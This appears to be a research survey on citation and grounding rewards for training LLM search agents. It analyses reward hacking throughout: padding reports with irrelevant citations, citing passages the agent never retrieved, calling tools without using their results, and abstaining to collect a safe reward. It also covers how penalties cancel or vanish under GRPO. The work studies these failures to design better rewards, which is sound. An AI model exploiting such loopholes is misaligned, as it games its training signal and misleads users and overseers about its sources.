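Suppose a report makes 25 claims. It cites five authorities four times each, one of the five does not exist, and one paragraph containing five claims has no citation. The model then adds a real but irrelevant authority to that paragraph. Validity rises from 4/5 to 5/6, a gain of 0.033, and diversity rises from 5/10 to 6/11, a gain of 0.045. Factuality loses at most 0.05 on each of the five claims, which lowers the average by at most 0.01. With equal weights, the irrelevant citation would raise the total score, so the guard discourages repetition but still rewards padding with different sources. Factuality would need about eight times the weight of each of the other two components to cancel the gain.

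The training results were more encouraging. In the smaller Thomson model, the share of uncited claims fell from 13% to about 1%, mostly in the first half of the training stage. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the easy solution of attaching citations to paragraphs that had none. The share of irrelevant claims fell more slowly, from 19% to 14%, while the share of entailed claims rose from 47% to 65%. The balance therefore moved towards support, from about 0.40 irrelevant claims per entailed claim to 0.22.

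The training judge produced these labels, and all the rewards were active at once, so the curves cannot show what the existence check would have done without the support score. They are evidence against the idea that including an existence check in a reward must fill reports with irrelevant sources.

Chen and colleagues also found that, before this stage, some models answered research questions without using the search tools they had. A typical report written this way cited seven web addresses. They class every such address as invented because the model had fetched nothing. But a model can recall a real address from training, so the test shows that the model didn't retrieve the sources, but they may still exist. To discourage this behaviour, they trained on pairs of responses in which the preferred one searched at least once and the rejected one answered immediately.

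### When relevance is enough

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an openly available research agent with a simpler mixture:

citation reward = 0.6 · (average F1 over claims) + 0.4 · (share of cited identifiers that resolve)

An identifier resolves if it matches an entry in a store of text snippets. F1 combines two judgements about a claim, r for recall and p for precision:

F1 = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0

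For a claim with citations, r is 1 if the cited snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not. Precision, p, is 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if not. This is a much weaker requirement than precision in ALCE, where a citation has to contribute to support. For a claim that needs a citation but has none, r is 0 and p is 1.

An unsupported claim scores zero whether it has no citation, an irrelevant one, or one that is relevant but does not support it, because r is 0 in each case. Attaching a random snippet to such a claim therefore does not lower its score. If the answer had no citations, adding the first real identifier raises the second part of the reward from 0 to 0.4, even if the snippet is irrelevant. A separate format reward adds 0.3, before any weighting against the other rewards, for including at least one citation in the correct tags.

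Adding irrelevant citations to a supported claim also carries little penalty. The judge reads all the snippets for a claim as one block. If one snippet supports the claim and five are on other subjects, the block still contains the support and is still relevant, so r and p can both remain 1. Citing everything might even help, since any extra snippet could support the claim. The main risk is that the judge could make mistakes on a very long block.

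The judge's instructions can weaken the test further. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights, and its prompt counts a statement as fully supported when the snippet supports "most information" in it. A sentence that matches its source except for one wrong number could therefore count as fully supported. Even if the judge called it partly supported, a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1 would give an F1 of 0.67.

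None of this shows that DR Tulu learned to pad. Its main reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. During training, a language model compared the agent's latest answers and added criteria, including negative ones for unwanted behavior. Shao and colleagues say a negative criterion can suppress, for example, copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, but they do not measure how often this copying happened.

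They also split one training run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without. The branches performed comparably on benchmarks, which is good evidence that the citation reward was not driving the overall improvement. It is weaker evidence about padding, because a benchmark average can stay level while the mix of supporting and irrelevant citations changes.

### Rewarding the right source

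In *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a small model receives a passage from a scientific paper with one citation hidden. It searches Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, and must choose a paper that the search returned, which guarantees that the paper exists. The reward is 1 if the choice matches the author's own citation and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no reward for choosing a real but unrelated paper.

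Training on 350 passages raised the rate of correct matches on 299 new passages from 49.4% to 59.8%. Most of the improvement came from better searching. The hidden paper appeared in the search results 58.6% of the time before training and 68.1% after. When it appeared, it was chosen 84.2% of the time before training and only slightly more often, 87.7%, after.

This reward depends on a human having already cited something, so it cannot score a new claim. It also gives no credit for a different paper that supports the passage equally well, and it rewards the author's choice even when that choice was bad. Choi and colleagues treat checking for support as a separate, later step.

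Question sets with labelled evidence allow a similar reward. *RAG-RL* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a question along with a mix of useful passages and distractors. The citation reward is 5 times the share of useful passages that the answer cites, minus 2 for each incorrect citation. If there are two useful passages, an answer that cites only those two scores 5, while one that also cites 18 distractors scores 5 − 36 = −31.

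How likely a guess must be to be correct before it raises the expected reward varies widely between these rewards. The values in the table apply when the judge makes no mistakes, and they count only the part of the reward that concerns support. The RAG-RL value is for a case with two useful passages.

| Reward | A guessed citation pays if its chance of support exceeds | Effect of adding an irrelevant citation to a supported claim |
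|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 0% | None, if the judge still finds the support |
| Chen and colleagues | 5.3% | None, if the judge still finds the support |
| Huang, Hu and colleagues | 25% | Loses 0.2 |
| Huang, Madala and colleagues | 44% | Loses 2 |

In practice, a judge sometimes accepts a passage that doesn't support the claim, and the citation is then rewarded as if it did. The most lenient judge that Goo and colleagues tested accepted 46% of non-supporting passages. With that judge, attaching such a passage to an uncited claim would raise the expected score under the first three rewards in the table. With the strictest judge, which accepted 3%, it would raise the expected score only under the first.

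These rewards also don't test whether the model relied on the sources it cites. *SelfCite* (2025) addresses this by measuring how the probability of the model's statement changes when the cited sentences are removed or are the only ones kept.

### Citing everything

If a reward checks only whether the necessary evidence appears among the citations, the safest strategy is to cite every document the search returned. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, call this "citation hacking" and penalise it when training a search agent. Their LLM judge gives each answer a coverage score, based on how many of the necessary facts the citations contain, and a redundancy penalty. The penalty is 0 if every citation is useful and rises in steps to 1 if more than about half are redundant or irrelevant.

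Before combining the scores, the training software standardises each one separately within its group of answers, in the same way that GRPO standardises a single reward. The resulting advantage is

2 · (answer score) + 3 · (coverage) − 1 · (redundancy)

After this standardisation, the redundancy penalty discourages extra citations only when they add no coverage. Suppose half the answers in a group cite only useful documents and cover 90% of the facts, while the other half cite everything, cover 100% of the facts and receive the maximum penalty. All the final answers are equally correct. After standardising, the careful answers have −1 for both coverage and redundancy, and the padded answers have +1 for both. The padded answers get an advantage of 3 − 1 = +2, and the careful ones get −2. The result would be the same if the careful answers covered 99% of the facts, because standardising removes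 the size of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues present the penalty as a precaution and do not report that their agent padded its citations. The same is true of the diversity score in Thomson. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write and answer peer reviews, similarly penalizes a ratio of citations to sources above 3.5. It also checks that the citations in the text exactly match the reference list. A ratio limit can catch a review that cites the same few papers repeatedly, but adding an irrelevant new paper lowers the ratio, which suggests that some of these guards would fail. Padding is a reasonable concern, but these guards are not evidence that any model has done it.

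### Safer claims and less useful answers

A model can also raise a support score by changing what it claims. A report with 20 claims, 13 of them entailed and seven uncited, scores (13 + 0.7) / 20 = 0.685 under the Thomson weights. Deleting the seven uncited claims raises the score to 1.0, far more than speculative citing is likely to achieve. This improves the report if the deleted claims were wrong but makes it worse if they contained the answer to the question.

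*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that models trained directly on an automatic factuality score learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers. A short answer made of safe statements can score better than a full one with a few errors, and true statements count even if they are irrelevant to the question. The remedy was to reward factual precision, detail and relevance together. On average across six benchmarks, this reduced the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points and made answers 23% more detailed, with no loss of overall helpfulness.

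Huang, Hu and colleagues found a smaller drop in scores when they removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the citation rewards. On QAMPARI, where each question has a list of correct answers, the model's score for finding them fell from 17.5% to 12.6%. On the other two question sets, the drop was less than one percentage point.

In the extreme case, an agent stops answering. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed amount for declining to answer. When they trained a model from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for declining, it declined 99.9% of the time. Without that reward, the same kind of model answered 49.3% of questions correctly. Declining required no searching and always earned the reward, so the model apparently settled on it before learning to search well. A model first trained on successful searches declined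 only 23.9% of the time, even when the reward for declining was 0.2.

Chen and colleagues try to prevent this kind of retreat by also rewarding completeness and relevance to the question. In a separate task based on supplied documents, they give credit for supporting more claims, with diminishing returns, so that an answer cannot score well by supporting only one or two easy claims. During training, clarity improved steadily while completeness stayed noisy and nearly flat. The model does not seem to have improved the support for its claims by leaving out more of what the experts' rubrics required.

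## A search agent's reward tested with real passages it never retrieved

A search log can show whether an agent retrieved the sources it cites. Liu and colleagues tested whether a reward that already checked this still scored citations to unretrieved sources too highly. They used saved outputs, before training any model on the reward.

### The base reward and three detectors

The agent searches a fixed corpus of passages and cites them by identifier. Each question needs facts from more than one passage, and the benchmark's annotators have marked the passages that contain them. The base reward for one attempt at a question is

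R₀ = 1.15a + 1.05g + 0.30c − 0.04t − 0.80v − 0.55h − 0.004ℓ

Here a is the quality of the answer, g is how well the evidence grounds it, and c is whether the output meets the format rules. The deductions are for tool use (t), invalid actions (v), signs of reward hacking (h) and length (ℓ). The value of h is the share of seven warning flags that the attempt raises. Three of the flags are for citing passages that the search did not return, passages that do not exist, and passages that the annotators did not mark. A single flag therefore lowers the reward by 0.55/7, or about 0.079, while a full point of grounding adds 1.05.

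Liu and colleagues then defined three detectors that each give an exact yes or no from the log. Each detector has a penalty that the researchers could add to the base reward.

| Detector | What it flags | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| U | An answer given without any search | 1.6 |
| L | A citation to a passage that is in the corpus but that the search never returned | 1.2 |
| F | A citation to an identifier that is not in the corpus | 1.0 |

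L is a stronger version of a flag already in the base reward. It raises the penalty for citing an unretrieved passage from about 0.079 to about 1.28.

### Changing only the citation

Two ordinary outputs usually differ in their answers, searches and length as well as their citations, so comparing their scores says little about any one of these. Liu and colleagues instead took a finished attempt, kept the question, searches and answer, and replaced a citation with a real passage that the search had not returned. They call this citation laundering. The paired margin is

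margin = (reward after the swap) − (reward before the swap)

A swap succeeds if the margin is zero or more, so a tie counts as a success.

To choose the new passage, a program ranked unretrieved passages by how many words they shared with the question and the agent's answer, and kept up to eight. The program could not see the correct answer or the annotators' marks. Liu and colleagues scored the top-ranked passage and, as a worst case, whichever of the kept passages earned the highest reward. An agent could not identify the worst case itself, because computing the reward requires the benchmark's answer key.

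The attempts came from Qwen3-8B on three question sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Liu and colleagues excluded attempts that already contained the violation under test, which left 593 questions. They also ran two control edits. One replaced a citation with a nonexistent identifier, and the other deleted every search but kept the answer and citations.

| Reward | Nonexistent passage succeeds | Top-ranked unretrieved passage succeeds | Worst of eight succeeds | Average worst-case margin |
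|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0% | 4.30% | 6.66% | −0.489 |
| Base + L | 0% | 0% | 0% | −1.689 |
| Base + U, L and F | 0% | 0% | 0% | −1.689 |
| Full bundle of penalties | 0% | 1.69% | 3.37% | −2.132 |

The base reward always rejected nonexistent passages. It also rejected every attempt with its searches deleted, because the warning flags lowered the reward more than the reduced tool use raised it. A reward for the correct answer alone accepted all these edits, since none of them changes the answer.

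With no successes in 593 independent questions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.50% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/593)). Liu and colleagues tested all eight combinations of the three detectors. No swaps succeeded when L was included, and the success rate stayed at 6.66% otherwise, so U and F added nothing on these questions.

The result for L is zero partly because L subtracts 1.2, which is more than the largest gain from any swap under the base reward, 0.81375. A penalty of 0.6 still let 3.2% of worst-case swaps succeed, and a penalty of 0.3 let 4.0% succeed. Any penalty above 0.81375 would have stopped every swap in this set, but a new set could contain a larger gain.

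The weakness in the base reward does not depend much on the model or on how passages are chosen. When Liu and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword ranking, 4.38% of top-ranked swaps succeeded, and the worst of 16 candidates succeeded in 13.74% of cases. On 3,829 saved HotpotQA attempts from four models, 13.69% of worst-case swaps succeeded. Adding L stopped all of them.

### Some of the unretrieved passages may support the answer

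The base reward deducts 0.079 for an unretrieved passage, so a swap can succeed only if it raises another part of the score. That part is most likely grounding, because the answer and searches stay the same. If the agent found the right answer but cited a poor passage for it, the swap might replace that passage with one the annotators had marked as evidence, and the score would rise for a good reason.

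Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but one of their comparisons fits the explanation. When they used the base reward to choose between the original citation and the swaps, it selected a swap in 7.32% of cases when the candidates shared words with the question and answer, but in only 0.84% when the candidates were random passages. A reward that ignored the source of a citation would have selected random passages far more often.

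This makes the 4.30% a poor estimate of how often the reward accepts non-supporting evidence. Some of the successful swaps probably point to passages that support the answer. These swaps are still misleading about where the answer came from, because the agent never saw those passages.

### When penalties cancel

The full bundle adds several further penalties to U, L and F, including one of 0.8 for citing a passage that the annotators did not mark as evidence. On average it punishes a swap more heavily than L alone does, yet it lets 3.37% of worst-case swaps through. The reason is that the paired margin depends on how each flag changes:

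new margin = base margin − sum of [penalty × (flag after − flag before)]

If a swap turns a flag on, the bracket is 1 and the penalty lowers the margin. If it turns a flag off, the bracket is −1 and the penalty raises the margin, because the swap removes a penalty that the original output incurred.

In one saved MuSiQue attempt, for example, the agent had cited a passage that triggered the 0.8 penalty. The swap replaced it with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved, and the penalty no longer applied.

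1. Under the base reward, the swap gains 0.81375.
2. L subtracts 1.2, so the margin becomes −0.38625 and the reward rejects the swap.
3. The full bundle also credits the swap with removing the 0.8 penalty. The margin rises to +0.41375, and the swap succeeds again.

The first number also supports the grounding explanation. It is exactly 1.05 × 0.775, which is how much the reward would rise if the grounding score rose by 0.775 and all other changes canceled out. The two relevant flags in the hacking term would cancel out, since one turns on as the other turns off.

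The same cancellation accounts for nearly all the bundle's failures. Worst-case swaps succeeded 13.92% of the time when the original citation had triggered the 0.8 penalty, compared with 0.22% when it had not. Every successful swap in the first group removed the penalty.

Adding penalties is safe against a given edit only if the edit cannot turn any of them off. A larger penalty for L would also have worked in the saved case, if it exceeded 0.81375 + 0.8 = 1.61375. Another option is to make one reward conditional on another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this when a model would otherwise pursue an easy objective at the expense of a harder one. A developer could give credit for grounding only when the agent had retrieved every passage it cited. If the whole 0.81375 came from grounding, the swap's margin would then be at most −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4, even under the full bundle.

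The bundle also penalised about a quarter of a separate set of 593 attempts that followed the rules on searching and citing, mostly because the annotators had not marked the cited passage. Annotators do not mark every passage that could support an answer, so some of those penalties probably fell on good citations.

### Two matched training runs

Liu and colleagues next used GRPO to train two copies of the same model, one on the base reward and the other on that reward plus L. Both runs used the same random seed, question order and settings. Each run stopped after 912 updates, having generated about 5 million tokens across 58,368 attempts. They then tested both models on 256 new questions from each of the three question sets.

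The model trained with L cited better evidence. Its citation precision was 2.02 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.46 to 3.56), and its support recall, the share of the marked passages that it cited, was 1.46 points higher (0.33 to 2.64). Unsupported citations fell by 1.69 points. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 1.43 points, but its 95% interval includes zero. Liu and colleagues had also required evidence that accuracy did not drop by more than 2 points on any question set. The model met this condition on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA but not on MuSiQue, where a drop of 3.52 points was still plausible.

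The penalty probably doesn't explain the better citations, because it rarely applied. Only 18 of the 58,368 training attempts, or 0.03%, cited a real passage that the search had not returned. These attempts fell in seven of about 7,300 groups, and the penalty changed the advantages in only five of those.

Five groups could still matter indirectly. A small change to one update alters the model slightly, so it may write different answers from then on, and the two runs drift apart, which could make citations better or worse by chance. The intervals measure uncertainty about the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, and each reward had only one run. Several runs of each, with different seeds, would show whether the improvement was more than chance.

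The violation did not become rarer either. In 3,840 test answers, the model trained on the base reward never cited a real passage that it hadn't retrieved, while the model trained with L did so seven times. Seven cases are too few to show that the penalty made the violation more common, especially since several may come from the same question.

### How GRPO can erase a penalty

Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, a penalty that every output shares disappears. Let rᵢ be the reward of output i before the penalty, and let Lᵢ be 1 if the output cites an unretrieved passage and 0 if it does not. Adding the penalty gives

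new reward of output i = rᵢ − 1.2Lᵢ

Subtracting the new group average leaves

(rᵢ − mean of r) − 1.2(Lᵢ − mean of L)

The second part is the penalty's contribution. If one output in a group of eight violates the rule, the mean of L is 1/8. The violating output loses 1.2 × 7/8 = 1.05 relative to its score without the penalty, and each of the others gains 0.15. If all eight violate it, the mean is 1 and every contribution is 1.2 × (1 − 1) = 0, because the penalty lowers each reward and the average by the same 1.2. The spread of the rewards is also unchanged, so dividing by the standard deviation cannot restore the penalty's effect.

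The average squared contribution within a group is

1.2² × (mean of L) × (1 − mean of L)

The signal from this penalty is largest when half the outputs break the rule and zero when all or none do. A model that always broke the rule would therefore receive no signal, however large the penalty.

Liu and colleagues use this result to explain why the penalty had no effect in two of the seven groups, but it cannot explain both. Two full groups of eight would contain 16 violations, and the other five must have had at least one each, so the total would be at least 21, but there were only 18.

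Dividing by the standard deviation could explain what happened in a group where only some outputs broke the rule. Suppose seven outputs have the same reward, and the eighth has a lower reward and is the only one that broke the rule. The penalty lowers the eighth output's reward further but increases the standard deviation in proportion, so its advantage stays at −2.65 and the others stay at +0.38. Liu, Dong and colleagues give a simpler case, in which two outputs with total rewards of 0 and 1 receive the same advantages as two with 0 and 2. Exactly equal rewards are less likely when length affects the reward, so this may not be what happened here.

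*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same penalised output can affect training strongly, weakly or not at all, depending on the other outputs in its group.

### A preference the model rarely acts on

The paired test shows that the base reward sometimes scores an unretrieved passage higher than the one the agent cited. The training logs show that the agent almost never cited unretrieved passages. Since a reward can reinforce only what the model produces, the paired test alone could lead a developer to overestimate how much training would encourage such citations.

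Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this directly. They trained a small model on mathematics, using as the only reward the verdict of an LLM judge that sometimes accepted junk answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of junk, they calculated its exposure before training:

exposure = (outputs per update) × (share of outputs of that kind) × (rate at which the judge accepts them)

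The model rarely wrote such answers on its own, so they planted 14 kinds at different rates in an earlier round of fine-tuning. The model then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of junk to take over was the one with the highest exposure, while the kind the judge accepted most often took over first in only six. In a run without planted examples, the model produced just five junk answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge.

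In a similar calculation for the search agent, a base reward that accepted 4.30% of 18 violations would reinforce the habit about 0.8 times in the entire run, or 1.2 times at the worst-case rate of 6.66%. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, each kind of junk had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it increased sharply. The estimate is crude because it takes the 18 violations from the run with the added penalty, the acceptance rates from edited citations rather than ones the model wrote, and the threshold from a different task. But even the worst-case figure would have to be about 200 times larger to reach the low end of the range in those runs.

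A habit that is rare at first may not stay rare. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) compared 325 training runs on coding problems that the model could pass by cheating. Models that started from the same point began cheating at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the learning rate. Some models that rarely cheated at first soon did so often. The search agent's 18 violations came from one training recipe, and they might have been more common under another.

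### Outside a closed corpus

The corpus may have kept violations rare, because to commit one the agent had to produce a valid identifier for a passage it had not been shown. This may be easier on the open web, where a model can recall the address of a well-known page from training.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, checked whether the links four chatbots cited in user-donated conversations appeared in the search results. About 5.3% of ChatGPT's 168,510 cited links were absent from the results, as were 4.6% of Claude's, 0.4% of Grok's and none of DeepSeek's. Amani and colleagues attribute these links to the models' memory, although users might have supplied some of them. These are shares of links rather than of whole attempts, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.03% in training, but they suggest that L would have more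 cases to act on in an agent that searches the web.

The test would also be harder to run on live web pages, because a page can have several addresses and its contents can change between the search and the check. In a closed corpus, each passage has one identifier and its text doesn't change. Liu and colleagues did not test live pages or citations written as free text.

Even a perfect log shows only that the search returned a source. Many search tools return short excerpts, and the agent decides whether to open the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). An unopened page would pass L if it appeared in the search results.

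Passing L also does not show that the passage supports the claim or that the agent used it to reach its answer. Proof-of-Use is a method intended to train an agent to use what it retrieves.

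## Search agents that call tools without relying on the results

A search agent can retrieve a relevant page and still answer from memory. A penalty for citing unretrieved passages would not catch this. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the term "tool-call hacking" for cases where an agent earns a high reward for its format and answer, although its reasoning does not causally depend on what the tools returned.

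Such agents usually learn from a reward with two parts:

R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_answer

R_format checks that the agent wrote its reasoning, tool calls and answer in the required form. R_answer scores the final answer, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose an agent searches, follows the format and answers correctly in two attempts, but takes the answer from the page in one and already knew it in the other. Both attempts score 1, so training favours neither. If the agent followed the format in a third attempt but took a wrong answer from a mistaken page, it would score only λ, less than in the attempt where it ignored the search results.

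The reward does encourage reliance indirectly, because an agent has to use its search results when it cannot recall or guess the answer. The problem mostly arises with questions the model could have answered without searching.

### The parts of the Proof-of-Use reward

Proof-of-Use first changes what the agent has to write. The software gives every search result an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must begin its reasoning by writing "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the results were helpful. If it writes "yes", it must also list the identifiers of the results it is using.

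The citation reward gives a step +1 if the verdict is well formed, a "yes" cites at least one identifier, a "no" cites none, and every identifier matches a result the tool returned. Otherwise the step gets −1. This combines an existence check with a retrieval check. An agent that always wrote "yes" and cited the first result without using it would get +1 on every step.

The perturbation reward targets agents that call tools without relying on the results. A program picks one step with a valid citation, alters the search results, and measures how the model's probability of writing "yes" changes from q before the alteration to q′ after it.

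- If the verdict was "yes", the program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic, and the reward is q − q′.
- If the verdict was "no", the program replaces one result with a relevant-looking passage written by a language model, and the reward is q′ − q.

Suppose the question is when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the search returns a page that gives the year, 1932. The model writes "yes" with a probability of 0.92. When the program swaps the page for a passage about beekeeping, the probability falls to 0.15. The reward is the difference, 0.77. If an agent wrote "yes" almost regardless of the page, its probability might fall only to 0.90, for a reward of 0.02.

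The result shows that the verdict depends on the page, but the answer may not. The program does not make the agent answer again from the altered page, so an agent that could give the year without the page can get the same 0.77. A page about the bridge that never mentioned its opening would probably also seem more helpful than one about beekeeping. In the "no" case, the planted passage can be false, so the reward favours an agent that readily accepts text that looks relevant.

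Swapping in another page about the bridge would be a stricter test, but it might train the agent less well. *IG-Search* (2026), which also compares real search results with replacements during training, averaged 0.430 across benchmarks when the replacements were random documents and 0.414 when they were low-ranked results for the same query. The low-ranked results were partly on topic, which weakened the contrast. Removing the documents gave 0.403, because the change in length introduced a bias.

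The third part of the reward combines a support check with a correctness check. One LLM judge scores how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and another score compares the answer with the reference:

answer reward = α · (support) + (1 − α) · (correctness)

The weight α shrinks as the agent's average correctness, c, rises:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c)))

Here τ is a threshold and κ controls how sharply the weight changes. The support check counts for less as the agent's answers become more accurate. With illustrative values of τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, support has 95% of the weight when average correctness is 0.2, but only 12% when it is 0.7.

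The final reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. With α at 0.12, an agent that recalls the year 1932, searches once and ignores the page can earn (1 + 0.77 + 1)/3 = 0.92. If it gives the same answer without searching, it earns nothing for citation, perturbation or support, and its total is 0.88/3 = 0.29. Proof-of-Use therefore rewards a search even when the agent does not need one.

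Ma and colleagues argue that writing the verdict first anchors the reasoning that follows. That is plausible, since a model generates each word from what it has already written. To test it, they would have to show that the answers changed too.

### Evidence from tool choice and accuracy

The main comparison is with DeepResearcher, an agent trained on the standard two-part reward, which Ma and colleagues retrained with the same tools as their own. They tracked how evenly each agent used its tools with a normalised entropy:

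H = −(sum of pᵢ · log pᵢ) / log K

The normalized entropy of an agent's tool calls is H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K, where K is the number of tools and pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. H is 1 when the agent uses all tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. DeepResearcher's entropy fell during training, while the Proof-of-Use agent's settled at an intermediate level. In tests, the retrained DeepResearcher made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens pages. If the rest went to a third tool, H was about 0.22.

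Ma and colleagues treat this narrowing as a sign of tool-call hacking, but entropy doesn't measure what an agent does with its results. An agent that uses only web search and reads every result carefully scores 0, while one that picks tools at random and ignores the results scores 1. DeepResearcher opened few pages, which suggests that it worked mostly from short excerpts. That is a poor way to do research, but the agent could still have relied on the excerpts.

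Proof-of-Use also gave more accurate answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, an LLM judge scored it at 78.0, compared with 67.4 for the retrained DeepResearcher. The gap was smaller on word overlap with the reference answer, 68.3 to 61.2. Proof-of-Use had the highest judge score on all seven question sets.

An agent can become more accurate by searching better, without relying more on what it finds. The Proof-of-Use agent was also first trained to imitate research transcripts from GPT-5. After imitation alone, it scored only 41.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so imitation does not explain the result by itself. A fairer comparison would give another agent the same imitation training and then train it on the standard reward.

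Ma and colleagues also varied parts of the reward. Perturbing two steps instead of one made training steadier and raised final performance. Using a fixed average of support and correctness slowed learning and lowered final performance, and removing the support score often made training collapse. These results measure task performance, so they show that the extra rewards help the agent learn, but not whether its answers depend on the evidence.

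In another test, the researchers added an irrelevant tool. On the biomedical question set BioASQ, DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while the Proof-of-Use agent's fell from 45.6 to 43.9. On a second biomedical set, DeepResearcher lost 4.5 points and the Proof-of-Use agent lost 0.4. The Proof-of-Use agent was more robust, but DeepResearcher's larger drops fit poorly with the claim that it ignored its tool results. An agent that ignored all its results should be barely affected by an irrelevant tool, unless the extra calls used up its limited number of steps.

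The most direct evidence is a single example in which Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues say this contrast is consistent across questions but don't report how often it occurs.

Agents that work with images provide clearer cases of tool use that doesn't inform the answer. *CodeV* (2025) reports that agents often answered correctly after cropping a part of the image that did not contain the object in question. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding a reward for tool use produced more tool calls, but the agent often answered before making them, so they could not have influenced the answer.

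### Searching with the evidence removed

Researchers can also test reliance by removing the pages that support the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) first measured how much models already knew. Given four attempts and no tools, the best model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions. When agents could search, more than half of their queries came from the model's own ideas rather than from retrieved material. When they retrieved supporting evidence, it appeared in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

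The searches affected the agents' answers, although the agents appeared not to rely on the results. When the researchers removed every supporting document from the collection, six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. If the agents had ignored their search results, the two scores should have been similar. They may have thought of the right answer and dropped it when they could not confirm it, or followed a misleading page.

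Rewarding an agent only for correct answers can make it less likely to decline to answer when it finds no evidence. If the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right is better. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested Search-R1, an earlier training method that uses such a reward. On questions whose supporting evidence the researchers had deleted, a 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer 47% before training and between 3% and 14% afterwards, across three runs.

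This is a real change during training, and the reward is a good explanation for it. Some of the answers may have relied on the remaining pages, so it is not quite tool-call hacking. A matching run that rewarded the model for declining to answer would make the cause clearer.

### Reasoning that skips the documents

Search-R1 agents write out their reasoning between searches, so a judge can check whether that reasoning uses the search results. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of Search-R1 with and without an additional reward for correct format. Average accuracy was nearly identical, at 0.431 without the format reward and 0.436 with it. But with the format reward, the score for reasoning that used the retrieved information fell from 0.608 to 0.363, and the share of answers that appeared in the preceding reasoning fell from 0.808 to 0.150. The agent with the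 format reward often went straight to its next query without discussing the documents, and kept searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

Even so, this agent probably relied on its documents. A comparable model trained without search averaged 0.276 on the same question sets. The retrieved text stays in the agent's input even when the agent doesn't discuss it, and presumably accounts for much of the extra accuracy. The format reward seems to have harmed the agent's visible reasoning more than its use of evidence.

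Xu and colleagues then rewarded reasoning that drew on the documents. This raised the reasoning score from 0.608 to 0.697 and accuracy to 0.447, although the same model supplied the reward and judged the reasoning. When they applied the reward from the start of training, the reasoning score reached 0.766 but accuracy was lower, at 0.433. They call this hacking of the faithfulness reward.

### Citations added after the answer

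A model that has already memorized that Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite a document that contains that fact. Wallat and colleagues point out that a model that learned the fact from the document would produce the same citation.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated their planting test on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still available.

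The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web text. Wallat and colleagues found a much higher rate, 57%, for relevant passages, but the two studies used different models and scoring rules.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control in which they planted nothing. It matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited 100% of these somewhere in its answer without planting and between 79% and 90% after planting, so the high rate after planting cannot be attributed to the planting.

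Khan and Bhuyan then ran the test on Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None was detectably better than the original model, and R-Search was worse on one question set by 3.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 points. They attribute the lack of improvement to the rewards, which did not depend on the citations and so gave the model no reason to change how it cites. However, the agents could not search during the test, and they might cite differently when they choose their own sources.

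A moved citation may also mean that the model is just following the instruction to cite the passages, since after planting, the passage contains words from the answer.

Experiments on the internals of one model make shallow matching more plausible. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple factual questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied internal activations from one run into the other. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as Uganda, appeared in both the document and the question. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that a citation can come from a process running in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

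### Changing the fact in the source

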